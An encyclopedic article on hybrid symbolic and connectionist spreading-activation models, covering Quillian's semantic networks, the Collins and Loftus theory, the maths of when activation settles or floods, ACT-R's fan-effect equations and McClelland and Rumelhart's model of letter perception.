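# Hybrid symbolic and dynamical connectionism: whether spreading-activation models can combine the strengths of symbolic AI and neural networks

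## Symbolic AI, neural networks and the case for combining them

Hybrid symbolic and dynamical connectionism is a family of models in cognitive science and artificial intelligence that store knowledge as named nodes and links, and compute by continuously changing numbers on those nodes. As in a symbolic program, a node may be named "dog" and be linked by a labelled relation to a node named "mammal". Each node also has an activation, a number for how strongly it is engaged at the moment, and passes part of that activation to its neighbours, as in a neural network. Psychologists have used such models since the 1960s to explain how people retrieve facts and choose between the senses of a word. Engineers have used them to read text, draw analogies and, more recently, give language models a memory. Researchers have long disputed whether these models keep the advantages of both symbolic AI and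 neural networks or lose some of each.

### Symbols and rules

Symbolic AI treats thinking as the manipulation of expressions according to their form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the example of a rule that takes any sentence of the form *p and q* and outputs *p*. From "Fred likes broccoli and Sam likes cauliflower" it yields "Fred likes broccoli". The rule depends on how the parts are arranged, not on what they mean, so it works equally well on two sentences that nobody has joined before. A system has a classical architecture if all its representations have parts arranged by a syntax and all its operations depend on that arrangement.

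The tokens themselves are arbitrary. Blank, Meeden and Marshall (1991), in *Exploring the Symbolic/Subsymbolic Continuum*, point out that a program with the symbol "waiter" in its data would run just as well if "xyz" replaced "waiter" everywhere. How the program runs depends entirely on the relations between tokens. Given "for all x, if x is a dog then x is a mammal" and "Fido is a dog", an inference program takes both expressions apart, matches "Fido" to x, and assembles "Fido is a mammal".

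Newell and Simon (1976), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, turned this practice into a general claim about intelligence. Their physical symbol system contains symbols, which are physical patterns that can be combined into expressions, and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in a way that depends on the object. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out, as a computer does with a stored program. The physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "sufficient" they mean that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence, and by "necessary" that any generally intelligent system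 will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system.

They offered this as an empirical hypothesis, like the doctrine that living things consist of cells, and accepted that it might be false. The claim of necessity is the one that matters for neural networks, because it implies that any network that thinks must contain symbols, whether or not its builder put them there.

### Units and weights

A neural network has no expressions on its surface. It consists of units, each with an activation that typically lies between 0 and 1, and of links between units, each with a positive or negative strength, its weight. The influence of one unit on another is the sender's activation times the weight of the link. The receiving unit adds up these influences:

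net input to *u* = Σ (activation of *i* × weight from *i* to *u*)

and an activation function converts the sum into the unit's own activation. Take a unit with a threshold of 0.65 and two incoming links of weight 0.4 and 0.3. With both senders at 1 the sum is 0.7, and the unit switches on. With either sender alone the sum is 0.4 or 0.3, and it stays off. The unit therefore computes "and". Lower the threshold to 0.25 and it computes "or". Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that networks of such units can carry out complex logical calculations.

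The symbolic rule for "and" operates on a sentence and can extract *p* from it. The unit's activation of 1 indicates that both of its inputs are on, but this activation has no parts, so nothing could recover "Fred likes broccoli" from it. This difference recurs throughout the dispute.

What a network has in exchange is a way of acquiring its own knowledge, which lies in the weights. A network with 100 input units, each linked to each of 100 output units, has 10,000 of them, too many to set by hand. The delta rule sets them from examples. After each example it changes every weight by

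learning rate × (desired output − actual output) × activation of the sending unit.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with only an input and an output layer cannot compute some simple functions, such as "one or the other but not both". Adding intermediate layers removes this limit. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams gave networks with intermediate layers a learning rule, backpropagation, which passes the error backwards from layer to layer.

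### One concept coded two ways

Such a network can represent a chimpanzee in two ways. In a localist representation, one unit stands for the concept. *Localist models in psychology* gives a more exact requirement, that each familiar item must have at least one unit that reaches its maximum activation for that item. In a distributed representation, the concept is a pattern over many units, each of which is also part of the patterns for other concepts. Each unit then stands for a microfeature, a small property that many things may share.

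In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) use an example about apes and onions to show the consequences of the choice. The microfeatures and numbers below are invented to illustrate their point with a calculation.

| | has hands | no tail | eats fruit | uses tools | heavy | sings | orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
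| Gorilla | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gibbon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Orangutan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose every microfeature is linked to a further unit, "likes onions", with all weights at 0 and a learning rate of 0.25. When the network is taught that chimpanzees like onions, the delta rule raises the weight from each of the four active units by 0.25, so the chimpanzee pattern produces an output of 1. The gorilla pattern shares three of those units, so it produces 0.75, although the network has been taught nothing about gorillas. If the network is then taught that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, and training keeps cycling through all three facts, the weights converge on 0.1 for each shared feature and 0.7 for "uses tools". Liking onions is now mostly specific to chimpanzees, and the output for gorillas has dropped to 0.3. Hinton and colleagues describe the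 same course, in which the estimate for gorillas rises, then falls, and may still end above where it started.

The cycling is necessary because a single lesson about gibbons, given straight after the lesson about chimpanzees, would lower the chimpanzee output from 1 to about 0.44. Sharing units helps the network generalise when the items are alike in the relevant way, but causes interference when they are not.

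In a localist network, by contrast, the lesson about chimpanzees strengthens only the link from the chimpanzee node to the onion node and leaves the gorilla node as it was. The usual remedy is to let activation spread between similar concepts. If a link of weight 0.5 joins the two apes, activating "gorilla" gives "chimpanzee" an activation of 0.5, and the onion knowledge applies at half strength. Hinton and colleagues concede that this makes the two schemes hard to distinguish, because in both, one concept activates many units. The main remaining difference is that a localist network has a single unit that serves as a "handle" for the concept. The handle makes it easy to attach a name, and easy for the builder to see what each part of the network stands for. Much of the disagreement between supporters and critics of hybrids is about whether the handle does anything more.

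### What each side does well

In *Hybrid Neural Systems*, Wermter and Sun (2000) write that, for engineering purposes, symbolic representations offer easy interpretation, explicit control, fast initial coding, abstraction and dynamic variable binding, which lets a placeholder such as x stand for Fido now and Rex a moment later. They credit neural representations with gradedness, learning, generalisation and fault tolerance. The small examples above show most of these strengths. A rule a programmer writes works immediately and exactly, while a network needs repeated training but can then give a sensible answer about an ape it was not trained on.

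The same sharing that causes interference also makes networks tolerant of damage. When many links each contribute a little to the output, losing a few makes it somewhat less accurate, whereas noise or lost circuitry in a classical computer typically causes outright failure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* notes. Networks also handle soft constraints, which are conditions that count for or against an answer but cannot rule it out on their own. Ordinary concepts seem to need such constraints. A tiger is a large black and orange feline, but an albino tiger is still a tiger, and no list of such exceptions is ever complete. A weighted sum handles the albino by giving it a lower score on one feature.

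Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, argued that symbolic programs could search systematically, rearrange complex structures and manage subgoals, but could not cope with exceptions or with large numbers of weak interactions. Networks were good at recognising patterns and retrieving knowledge, but poor at parsing, planning and doing more than one thing at a time. He thought that asking which approach was best was "simply a wrong question", and that the field needed larger architectures that use each kind of representation to make up for the other's defects. His criticism of networks has held up less well than his criticism of rigid rules. He was judging the small, weakly structured networks of 1990, whereas large language models, which are also neural networks, now parse, plan and write programs.

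Blank and colleagues point out that networks can in principle compute whatever a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can. The dispute is therefore about what each design does easily and what it does only after special construction. They also doubt that there are two camps at all. On their account, systems differ along three dimensions: how they represent things, how they compose representations, and how they operate on the result. A system can be symbolic on one dimension and not on another. For example, the program Copycat solves puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" Its finished answers are discrete symbolic structures, but hundreds of small competing processes build them, with no central control.

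### The hybrid hypothesis

The hypothesis behind this family of models, which is more specific than Minsky's call for cooperation, is that a system should keep the names and links of a symbolic network but replace all-or-nothing search over them with continuous activation. In an all-or-nothing search, a program follows links outward from a starting point. It has either reached a node or not, and a candidate either matches or fails. When a candidate fails, the program backs up and tries the next. With continuous activation, many candidates are active at once, each to some degree, and the degrees change as evidence comes in.

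Petrov and Kokinov (1999), in *Processing Symbols at Variable Speed in DUAL*, give the clearest argument for combining the two approaches. A system in a complicated environment has to be flexible, so it should rule out no candidate solution in advance. It also has to be efficient, so it cannot examine every candidate in full. It could meet both demands by keeping a running estimate of how promising each candidate is and distributing effort accordingly. Spreading activation supplies such an estimate with little computation, running all the time and gathering influence from many sources. It does not supply hierarchical structure, which many tasks require, so symbols are still needed. Each element in their architecture, DUAL, has labelled slots that refer to other elements and an activation that determines how fast its symbolic processing runs. An earlier paper on the same architecture, *The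 Context-Sensitive Cognitive Architecture DUAL*, explains that the symbolic part represents knowledge, while the connectionist part represents how relevant that knowledge is to the present context.

Both symbolic AI researchers and connectionists have grounds for rejecting this kind of hybrid. A follower of Newell and Simon can accept every detail of DUAL and reply that thinking is still symbol manipulation, with activation as one more heuristic for ordering a search. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, defends a version of connectionism in which units correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use, and the network satisfies soft numerical constraints among them. Concepts and hard rules are only approximate, higher-level descriptions of the result. On that view, a node named "dog" is too coarse to be a basic unit. Hendler (1988), in *Spreading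 Activation over Distributed Microfeatures*, tried to narrow the gap between the two kinds of network by showing that simple inferences of the kind made with nameable nodes can also come from passing activation over weights set by a distributed learning procedure.

These objections suggest two tests for any particular system. The first is to scramble its names and link types. If its behaviour stays the same, the symbols were only labels for the builder. The second is to replace its activations with a fixed search order. If its behaviour again stays the same, the numbers were unnecessary. A hybrid in the strict sense behaves differently after either change, because its symbols and continuous numbers both affect what it does next.

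### Kinds of hybrid

Researchers have applied the word "hybrid" to many other systems. Wermter and Sun sort the field into three kinds. One kind, the unified architecture, uses only neural components, but an observer can interpret its nodes or links as symbols. SHRUTI, which Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde published in 1993, is an example. Its clusters of units stand for predicates such as "gives", "owns" and "can sell". SHRUTI passes activity between these clusters to infer, from the fact that John gave Josephine a book, that she can sell it.

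Transformational architectures translate between symbolic and neural forms. KBANN (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) converts logical rules into a network that then learns from examples, while other systems extract rules from a trained network. *Neural-symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) describes a cycle that does both: inserting background knowledge, training the network, running it, and extracting the improved knowledge as symbols. However, only the network is active while the system runs.

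Modular architectures contain separate symbolic and neural components that exchange results. In the most loosely coupled systems, one component finishes before the other starts. In the most tightly coupled, such as Ron Sun's CONSYDERR, each node in one component is linked to a corresponding node in the other.

Spreading-activation hybrids are mostly unified systems of the localist form. What follows covers these hybrids and the modular systems in which activation and symbols interact at every step. Some systems are hard to classify as unified or modular. Wermter and Sun classify as modular an inference system that alternates between neural similarity and marker passing, in which discrete tags travel along the links of a network. DUAL, in which every element has a small symbolic processor and an activation, could be classified either way. Use of the term "hybrid" also varies. In *Dimensions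 of Neural-symbolic Integration*, Bader and Hitzler call systems "integrated" if their symbolic processing emerges from neural structures, and reserve "hybrid" for systems outside that class, so SHRUTI would not be a hybrid in their sense.

### Chronology

This line of work begins with Ross Quillian's 1966 thesis, whose program compared word meanings by searching outward through a network of concepts. Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus made spreading activation a theory of human memory in 1975. McClelland and Rumelhart's *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception* (1981) modelled reading with detectors for features, letters and words that excite and inhibit one another, and *Phenomenologically Plausible Parsing* (1984) applied a settling network to ambiguous sentences. Backpropagation revived neural networks in 1986, and a year later Hendler's *Marker-Passing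 and Microfeatures* combined symbolic markers with numerical spreading. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that connectionism cannot explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's *Connectionism and the Mind* (2002) dates the peak of the resulting debate to around 1991. Smolensky's tensor products (1990), SHRUTI (1993) and Chris Eliasmith's semantic pointers (2013) offered ways to bind roles to fillers in a network, while DUAL (1994) used activation to steer symbolic processing. In 2018 João Loula, Marco Baroni and Brenden Lake tested whether trained networks could interpret new combinations of familiar commands, and found that they generalised accurately to some new phrases but performed very poorly on commands of unfamiliar length. Large language models have since shifted the debate to networks without hand-built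 symbols, and by 2026 engineers were giving these models external graph memories in which activation spreads among named nodes, much as Collins and Loftus had described.

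## How activation spreads through a network of named concepts

### Tags that meet

The first spreading-activation program compared the meanings of two English words. For *Semantic Memory*, Quillian (1966) coded dictionary definitions by hand and joined them into one network of nodes and labelled links. Given "cry" and "comfort", the program searches outward from both nodes, alternating between them. It tags each new node with the word where that search began and the node it just came from, but puts no numbers on the nodes.

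The program checks each node it reaches for a tag. If the node has a tag from the other word, the two searches have met, and the program follows the second parts of the tags back to both starting points. If the tag is from the same word, the program has already visited the node and goes no further, which prevents loops. If there is no tag, the program adds one and moves on.

The paths from "cry" and "comfort" meet at "sad". The program then turns them into rough English, stating that "CRY2 IS AMONG OTHER THINGS TO MAKE A SAD SOUND" and that to comfort can be to make something less sad. The digit marks one dictionary sense of "cry", so the search has also picked out which sense applies. Quillian saw this as a step towards understanding sentences such as "After the strike, the president sent him away", in which "president" suggests that the strike is a labour dispute. Replacing "president"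 with "umpire" would suggest baseball instead.

The search could also connect facts entered separately. Given the words "plant" and "live", the program found a path through two definitions: a plant gets food from the air, and food is what a being must take in to stay alive. Quillian counted this as a simple inference and expected a full dictionary to allow a great many. If each node leads to three others, more than 88,000 paths of up to ten nodes start from a single word.

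That abundance is also a weakness, because two all-or-nothing searches that have gone far enough will meet almost anywhere, and the tags don't indicate which meetings are more relevant. The program only finds the shorter paths first.

### The hierarchy and its reaction times

If people search memory in the same way, they should take longer to follow longer paths. Allan Collins and Quillian tested this in *Retrieval Time from Semantic Memory* (1969). They assumed a hierarchy in which a canary is a bird and a bird is an animal, with each property stored only at the highest level to which it applies. "Can sing" belongs to the canary node, "can fly" to the bird node and "has skin" to the animal node. People took about 1.31 seconds to confirm that a canary can sing, 1.38 seconds that it can fly and 1.47 seconds that it has skin. Collins and Quillian estimated that each step up the hierarchy added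 roughly 75 milliseconds.

Later results did not fit the hierarchy. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a penguin is, although each is one link from "bird". Lance Rips, Edward Shoben and Edward Smith reported in 1973 that people were quicker to classify some mammals as animals than as mammals, the reverse of what the hierarchy predicts. A rival theory explained both findings by proposing that people compare an item's features with those of the category, and that typical members match quickly. Hampton (1997) timed judgements about 531 words in 12 categories and found that how typical a member was and how readily people produced it when given the category name independently predicted the times. The second predictor looks more like the strength of an association than like a similarity.

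In *Semantic Memory Redux*, Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic taught people new hierarchies because familiar words bring uncontrolled associations. One experiment used shapes whose colours, sizes and textures implied the hierarchy, another used nested categories of invented bugs, and a third used an explicit tree of new categories. None of the three produced the pattern of response times that a step-by-step search predicts. That pattern appeared only in a fourth experiment, in which people learned the hierarchy as pairs of category names and had no features to compare. Murphy and colleagues conclude that people can store a hierarchy and reason along it, but avoid doing so when they can. They still think such reasoning happens. For example, anyone who is told that a friend owns a "muffelet", a new kind of dog, can infer that it has four legs without having stored any features of muffelets.

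### From tags to quantities

In 1975, Collins and Loftus addressed problems with the earlier network model by making activation graded. In their theory, links differ in strength, activation weakens as it travels and fades with time, and activation from different sources adds up. An intersection counts only if its activation reaches a threshold. "Robin" can have a stronger link to "bird" than "penguin" has, which explains the typicality effect. A direct link can also bypass a level of the hierarchy.

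The theory also explained priming, the faster recognition of a word after a related one. In 1971 David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt had shown people two strings of letters and asked whether both were words. People answered 85 milliseconds faster for related pairs such as "nurse" and "doctor" than for unrelated pairs. In the theory, "nurse" passes some activation to "doctor", so "doctor" needs less additional activation to be recognized.

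If the theorist may set every link strength separately, the theory can fit almost any order of reaction times, so it rules out far fewer results than the 1969 hierarchy did.

Most later versions share a simple rule. At each step a node keeps part of its activation, receives some from its neighbours, and receives any input from outside:

new activation of *i* = (1 − *d*) × old activation of *i* + *r* × Σ (weight from *j* to *i* × activation of *j*) + input to *i*

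Here *d* is the rate of decay and *r* the rate of spread. Write **a** for the list of all activations, **x** for the list of inputs and **L** for the table of link weights. The rule for the whole network is then

**a**(*t* + 1) = (1 − *d*) **a**(*t*) + *r* **L a**(*t*) + **x**.

At rest, the activations before and after a step are equal. Call them **a\***. Cancelling **a\*** from both sides leaves *d* **a\*** = *r* **L a\*** + **x**, and therefore

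**a\*** = (*d* **I** − *r* **L**)⁻¹ **x**,

where **I** is the identity matrix. Expanding the inverse makes the result easier to read:

**a\*** = (1/*d*) [**x** + (*r*/*d*) **L x** + (*r*/*d*)² **L**² **x** + …].

The first term is the direct input, the second is the activation that arrives over one link, the third is the activation that arrives over two, and so on. Each further link multiplies the contribution by *r*/*d*. When *r* is much smaller than *d*, distant concepts receive very little, so activation fades with distance, as Collins and Loftus wanted.

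### When activation dies out and when it floods

The network reaches this resting state only if the series converges. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of **L**, which measures how much the links multiply activation on each pass. If no weight is negative, any departure from the resting state eventually grows or shrinks by a factor of 1 − *d* + *r*λ per step. Activation therefore settles when

*r*λ < *d*,

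and, once the input stops, it dies out. If *r*λ is greater than *d*, activation that gets into the well-connected part of the network feeds on itself and grows without limit. The formula for **a\*** may still return numbers in that case, but the network never settles on them. Inhibition, through negative weights, calls for a check of every eigenvalue.

If there are three links from each node, as Quillian estimated, and every link has a weight of 1, then λ is 3. With a decay of 0.4 and a spread of 0.1, the total activation shrinks by a tenth at every step, and about half a percent is left after 50 steps. If the spread is 0.15, the total grows by 5% a step and reaches more than eleven times its starting value after 50. Well-connected nodes raise λ. A single hub with two-way links to 100 neighbours has a λ of 10 by itself, so the spread has to stay below a tenth of the decay for activation to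 die out.

Capping each node's activation stops the values from growing, but much of the network then sits at the cap and relevant nodes no longer stand out. Dividing each node's output among its outgoing links works better. If every node has at least one outgoing link, λ is then exactly 1 for a network of any size, and the condition becomes *r* < *d*. The resting state of this version is, up to a constant, personalised PageRank, which is the share of time a random walker spends at each node if it keeps jumping back to the starting nodes. *Spreading activation, a quaint and useful cogsci AI idea*, by the programmer scijones, describes the same equivalence informally, as a choice between picturing a continuous flow and many walks through the graph.

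### Genghis Khan, and the word "not"

Suppose someone asks, "Who was that barbaric Mongol warlord?" The words activate three nodes, "warlord", "barbarian" and "Mongol", and we want to know which other node becomes most active. "Genghis Khan" has links from all three, "Attila the Hun" from "warlord" and "barbarian", "yurt" from "Mongol" only, and "salmon" from none. All weights are 1, the decay is 0.5, the spread is 0.2, and the three cue nodes stay at an activation of 1.

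| | after 1 step | after 2 steps | after 3 steps | at rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genghis Khan | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| Attila the Hun | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| yurt | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| salmon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network identifies Genghis Khan without storing the sentence "Genghis Khan was a barbaric Mongol warlord" or processing "salmon". If the links run both ways and each cue node receives a steady input of 0.5, feedback raises the resting values to 4.88, 3.47 and 1.40 but leaves their order unchanged. This two-way network is close to its limit because λ is about 2.17, and a spread of 0.25 would flood it with activation. "Salmon" would still stay at zero because it has no links to the other nodes.

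A query for someone who is *not* a barbaric Mongol warlord contains the same three words, so it activates the same three nodes, and the Genghis Khan node again becomes the most active.

Adding a node for "not" does not help. The update rule is linear, so the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each alone. A "not" node therefore adds or subtracts a fixed amount at each candidate, regardless of which word the "not" applies to. Suppose its link to "Genghis Khan" is negative enough to push him below the others here. It will push him down just as far when the question is "Which barbaric Mongol warlord was not a Roman?", even though he is a good answer to that question.

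A better repair is to give the negated words negative input. With "person" at +1 and the three cues at −1, Genghis Khan falls to −0.8, and Marie Curie, linked only to "person", rises to 0.4. But this requires analysing the sentence's structure before any activation spreads, to establish that "not" applies to those three words and not to "person". The repair also wrongly lowers Attila's activation because he was a barbarian and a warlord, even though he is a correct answer because he was not a Mongol. The sentence excludes only people who have all three properties, and a sum of separate penalties cannot represent that condition.

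People may well think of Genghis Khan first too, and then reject him, so a wrong first candidate is weak evidence against spreading activation as an account of how ideas come to mind. But the network has no way to reject him. Unlike Quillian's tags, an activation of 1.2 doesn't record where each search started or how it reached a node.

### ACT-R's equations

John Anderson's ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition, divides the labour. Rules do the checking, while activation determines which memory comes back and how soon. Its memories are "chunks", small records with named slots, such as one that has "lawyer" in the person slot and "store" in the place slot. In the version that ACT-R's *Unit 5* (2005), a tutorial, sets out, the activation of chunk *i* is

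*A*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ + Σ *W*ⱼ *S*ⱼᵢ + noise.

The base-level activation, *B*ᵢ, reflects how often and how recently the chunk has been used. Brasoveanu (2015), in *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory*, gives it as the logarithm of a sum over past uses, *B*ᵢ = ln Σ *t*ₖ^(−0.5), where *t*ₖ is the time since the *k*-th use. Uses 4, 25 and 100 seconds ago contribute 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so *B*ᵢ is ln 0.8, or −0.22. If the chunk goes unused for another 100 seconds, *B*ᵢ drops to −1.35. Each use's contribution shrinks by a smaller fraction per second as the use ages, whereas the decay in the general update rule removes the same fraction at every step.

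The sum is the spreading. Each item *j* in the current goal is a source, and the sources share a total activation of 1 equally, so two sources get *W*ⱼ = 0.5 each. The associative strength *S*ⱼᵢ is zero if the chunk does not contain the item. If it does,

*S*ⱼᵢ = *S* − ln(fanⱼ),

where *S* is a constant and the fan is the number of chunks that contain the item, plus one for the item itself. Retrieval time then falls exponentially as activation rises:

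time = *F* × e^(−*A*ᵢ).

Activation in these equations travels only one link, so it cannot flood the network. But this also removes an effect that some psychologists take as the characteristic sign of spreading. *Depth of spreading activation revisited* (McNamara and Altarriba, 1988) reports that "lion" speeds up the recognition of "stripes" as a word, presumably through "tiger". A one-link model can produce this effect only if some chunk joins "lion" to "stripes" directly.

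### The fan experiment

The logarithm of the fan is there because of an experiment that Anderson published in 1974. People memorised 26 sentences of the form "A hippie is in the park", in which each person and each place occurred in one, two or three sentences. Anderson (1983), in *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory*, describes how they drilled until they could recall every place for each person and every person for each place. They then saw sentences one at a time and judged whether they had studied them. The false sentences, or foils, recombined familiar people and places. These were the mean times in seconds:

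| Facts about the place | Studied: 1 fact about the person | Studied: 2 facts | Studied: 3 facts | Foil: 1 fact about the person | Foil: 2 facts | Foil: 3 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.111 | 1.174 | 1.222 | 1.197 | 1.221 | 1.264 |
| 2 | 1.167 | 1.198 | 1.222 | 1.250 | 1.356 | 1.291 |
| 3 | 1.153 | 1.233 | 1.357 | 1.262 | 1.471 | 1.465 |

The more facts people had learned about a person, such as a hippie, the longer they took to recognise any one of those facts. This fan effect is about equally strong for people and places. Anderson explained it by proposing that each concept can send out only a limited amount of activation, so the more links it has, the less activation each one receives.

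The ACT-R tutorial fits these data with *F* = 0.63, *S* = 1.6 and a base level of zero. The lawyer and the store each occur in one sentence, so each has a fan of 2 and an associative strength of 1.6 − ln 2 = 0.907. The chunk's activation is 0.5 × 0.907 + 0.5 × 0.907 = 0.907, and retrieval takes 0.63 × e^(−0.907) = 0.254 seconds. Reading the words, starting the retrieval and pressing the key take another 0.83 seconds, which gives a predicted total of 1.084 seconds, compared with the 1.111 that Anderson observed. For "The hippie is in the bank", with three facts about the hippie and two about the bank, activation falls to 0.358 and the predicted total rises to 1.271 seconds, compared with an observed 1.222.

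Substituting the equations into one another shows what the logarithm is for. It cancels against the exponential, which leaves

total time = 0.83 + 0.127 × √((person facts + 1) × (place facts + 1)).

When both counts rise together, each extra fact adds a constant 127 milliseconds. Across all 18 conditions, the model's times correlate at 0.86 with the observed times and differ from them by about 49 milliseconds on average. That is a respectable fit with two adjusted parameters, although the effects it must explain are at most a few hundred milliseconds.

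People take about 100 milliseconds longer to respond to foils than to studied sentences. In ACT-R, the model retrieves a sentence that shares only the person or only the place with the question, compares the two, and answers "no" when they don't match. Retrieving that sentence takes longer because it receives activation from one source instead of two. Anderson's earlier explanation, from 1983, was that people wait for activation from the two concepts to meet and answer "no" if it hasn't met within a set time. Both accounts predict slower responses to foils and a fan effect for them.

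### Where the fan effect stops

The fan effect seems to imply that experts should be the slowest people to retrieve facts from their own field. Anderson called this a paradox and collected evidence for and against it. People who learned invented facts about George Washington, such as that he wrote *Tom Sawyer*, were slower to judge true facts about him. But people took 2.16 seconds to confirm that Ted Kennedy was a senator and 2.50 seconds to confirm that the less familiar Birch Bayh was one, although they surely knew more about Kennedy.

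Practice accounts for part of this. When people practised the same sentences for 25 days, seeing each one up to 600 times, response times with and without fan approached the same minimum of 0.36 seconds. The task also matters. In an experiment by Lynne Reder and Brian Ross, people only had to say whether a sentence was consistent with what they had studied, and extra facts on the same theme made them faster. Anderson's explanation is that the theme has its own node, and related facts add routes to it. The same network can produce a fan effect or its opposite, depending on which node the decision uses.

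Large fans cause a different problem. Laboratory experiments rarely go beyond four facts per concept, but Fisher, Fegley and colleagues, in *On the limits of spreading activation in ACT-R*, worked out what the equations imply for larger fans. With *S* at 1.6, the associative strength turns negative at four facts. At that point, accuracy on studied sentences in the tutorial model, once it includes guessing, drops from 100% to 50%. Raising *S* and adding some noise makes the decline later and more gradual, but accuracy still falls to the level of guessing. People, by contrast, know hundreds of facts about their own mothers and don't have to guess. Testing the equations at that scale is hard because the number of sentences to learn grows with the square of the fan. Fisher and colleagues estimate that a fan of 100 would require 11 to 33 hours of study.

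### Two explanations without spreading

Roger Ratcliff and Gail McKoon's *A Retrieval Theory of Priming in Memory* (1988) explains priming without activation spreading through a network. In their compound-cue theory, the prime and the target form a joint cue in short-term memory. This cue makes contact with everything in long-term memory at once, and the response is fast if the cue is familiar. In one version, familiarity is the sum, over all stored items, of the product of each item's associations with the two words.

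Suppose a word has an association strength of 1 with itself and its close associates and 0.2 with everything else, and memory holds only "lion", "tiger" and "chair". The pair "lion, tiger" scores 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 2.04. The pair "chair, tiger" scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. "Lion" therefore primes "tiger" even though no activation passes between them.

Both theories also predict priming from "lion" to "stripes", so it does not distinguish them. In the compound-cue theory, both words are strongly associated with "tiger", so the product for that item is high and the pair is familiar. The predictions differ only for a longer chain, such as "mane" to "stripes" through "lion" and "tiger". No single item is then close to both words, so this version of the compound-cue theory predicts no priming. Spreading activation predicts a small effect, near the limit of what reaction times can detect.

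*A Neuronal Basis for the Fan Effect* (Phil Goetz, 2000) represents concepts as distributed patterns in two networks, instead of giving each concept its own node. A third group of units, a "convergence zone", stores which patterns have occurred together. When a pattern appears in the first network, the zone settles into a stable state and recalls the associated pattern in the second. The model's dynamics and error rates closely resemble Anderson's results. Interference should arise in such a memory because one pattern can be associated with several others. If "hippie" has occurred with three places, its pattern pulls the zone towards three stored states at once, and the pull towards the right one has to overcome the other two. The model does not divide activation among a concept's neighbours, since none of its links represents a fact.

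Reaction times are poor evidence for named nodes. The fan effect shows that facts sharing a concept compete during retrieval, and priming shows that related words help each other. A network of labelled nodes predicts both, but so do theories based on joint cues or overlapping patterns, and each theory has enough adjustable parameters to fit a small table of reaction times. A psychologist who wants to argue for the node "hippie" needs other evidence, such as an operation that requires a separate token for hippies.

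Meghdadi, Duff and Demberg (2026), in *Integrating language model embeddings into the ACT-R cognitive modeling framework*, replaced ACT-R's hand-coded associations with similarities between word embeddings, the distributed vectors that language models learn from text. They used the model to predict how quickly people recognised the second word in more than 6,600 pairs. With word length and frequency alone, the rank correlation with human times was 0.48. Adding similarity raised it to 0.50. Adding a fan penalty, computed from how close the first word lies to its 20 nearest neighbours, raised it to 0.51, a small but statistically significant gain. Each word still has its own chunk, but the strengths between chunks and the fan are computed from the embeddings. Meghdadi and colleagues suggest running a fully distributed model of memory on the same pairs, which would test whether the chunks contribute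 anything to the fit.

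## How competing nodes settle on one interpretation

In the Genghis Khan network, the node for Attila the Hun kept two-thirds as much activation as the winner. That is harmless when searching memory for candidates, but a problem when the nodes stand for readings that cannot both be right, such as two senses of "strike" in one sentence. Pollack and Waltz, in *Natural Language Processing Using Spreading Activation and Lateral Inhibition*, also warn of flooding, which they call "heat death". One remedy is lateral inhibition, which uses negative links between incompatible nodes at the same level. The more active node suppresses its rival more strongly than the rival suppresses it, so a small lead can grow until only one remains active.

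### Reading a letter inside a word

McClelland and Rumelhart built their 1981 model of reading on this kind of competition. It has nodes for visual features, for each letter in each of four positions, and for 1,179 four-letter words. A letter node excites the words that have that letter in that position and inhibits the rest. Active words inhibit one another and send excitation back to their own letters. At each time step, node *i* adds up its input:

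*n*ᵢ = Σ (excitatory weight × activation of sender) − Σ (inhibitory weight × activation of sender)

Only senders with an activation above zero count. The node's activation *a* then changes by

*n*(*M* − *a*) − *θ*(*a* − *r*) if *n* is positive, and

*n*(*a* − *m*) − *θ*(*a* − *r*) if *n* is negative.

Here *M* is the ceiling (1) and *m* is the floor (−0.2). Decay, at a rate *θ* of 0.07, pulls the node back towards its resting level *r*, which is 0 for letters and between −0.05 and 0 for words, depending on how common the word is. The factor (*M* − *a*) shrinks as the node nears the ceiling, so excitation cannot flood the network as it can under the linear rule. A word whose activation falls below zero sends no output, so it stops inhibiting the winner. The floor is close to zero so that a suppressed node can recover quickly.

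These numbers are enough to show why a letter is easier to see inside a word. With a steady positive input and a resting level of 0, the activation stops changing when *n*(1 − *a*) = 0.07*a*, or

*a* = *n* / (*n* + 0.07).

The model's typeface has 14 features, and each one that matches adds 0.005 to a letter's input. A fully visible letter with no support from any word therefore has an input of 0.07, and its activation levels off at 0.5. A letter in a word also receives 0.30 times the word's activation, and the word receives 0.07 times the activation of each of its four letters. Once rival words have dropped out, solving for both activations together gives about 0.81 for each letter and 0.76 for the word.

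Gerald Reicher had found the corresponding effect in people in 1969. He flashed a word, an unpronounceable string or a single letter, covered it with a patterned mask, and asked which of two letters had appeared in a given position. After WORK, for example, the choice might be between K and D. Both make a word, so knowing the other three letters does not help with guessing. People were still more accurate with words than with strings or even single letters.

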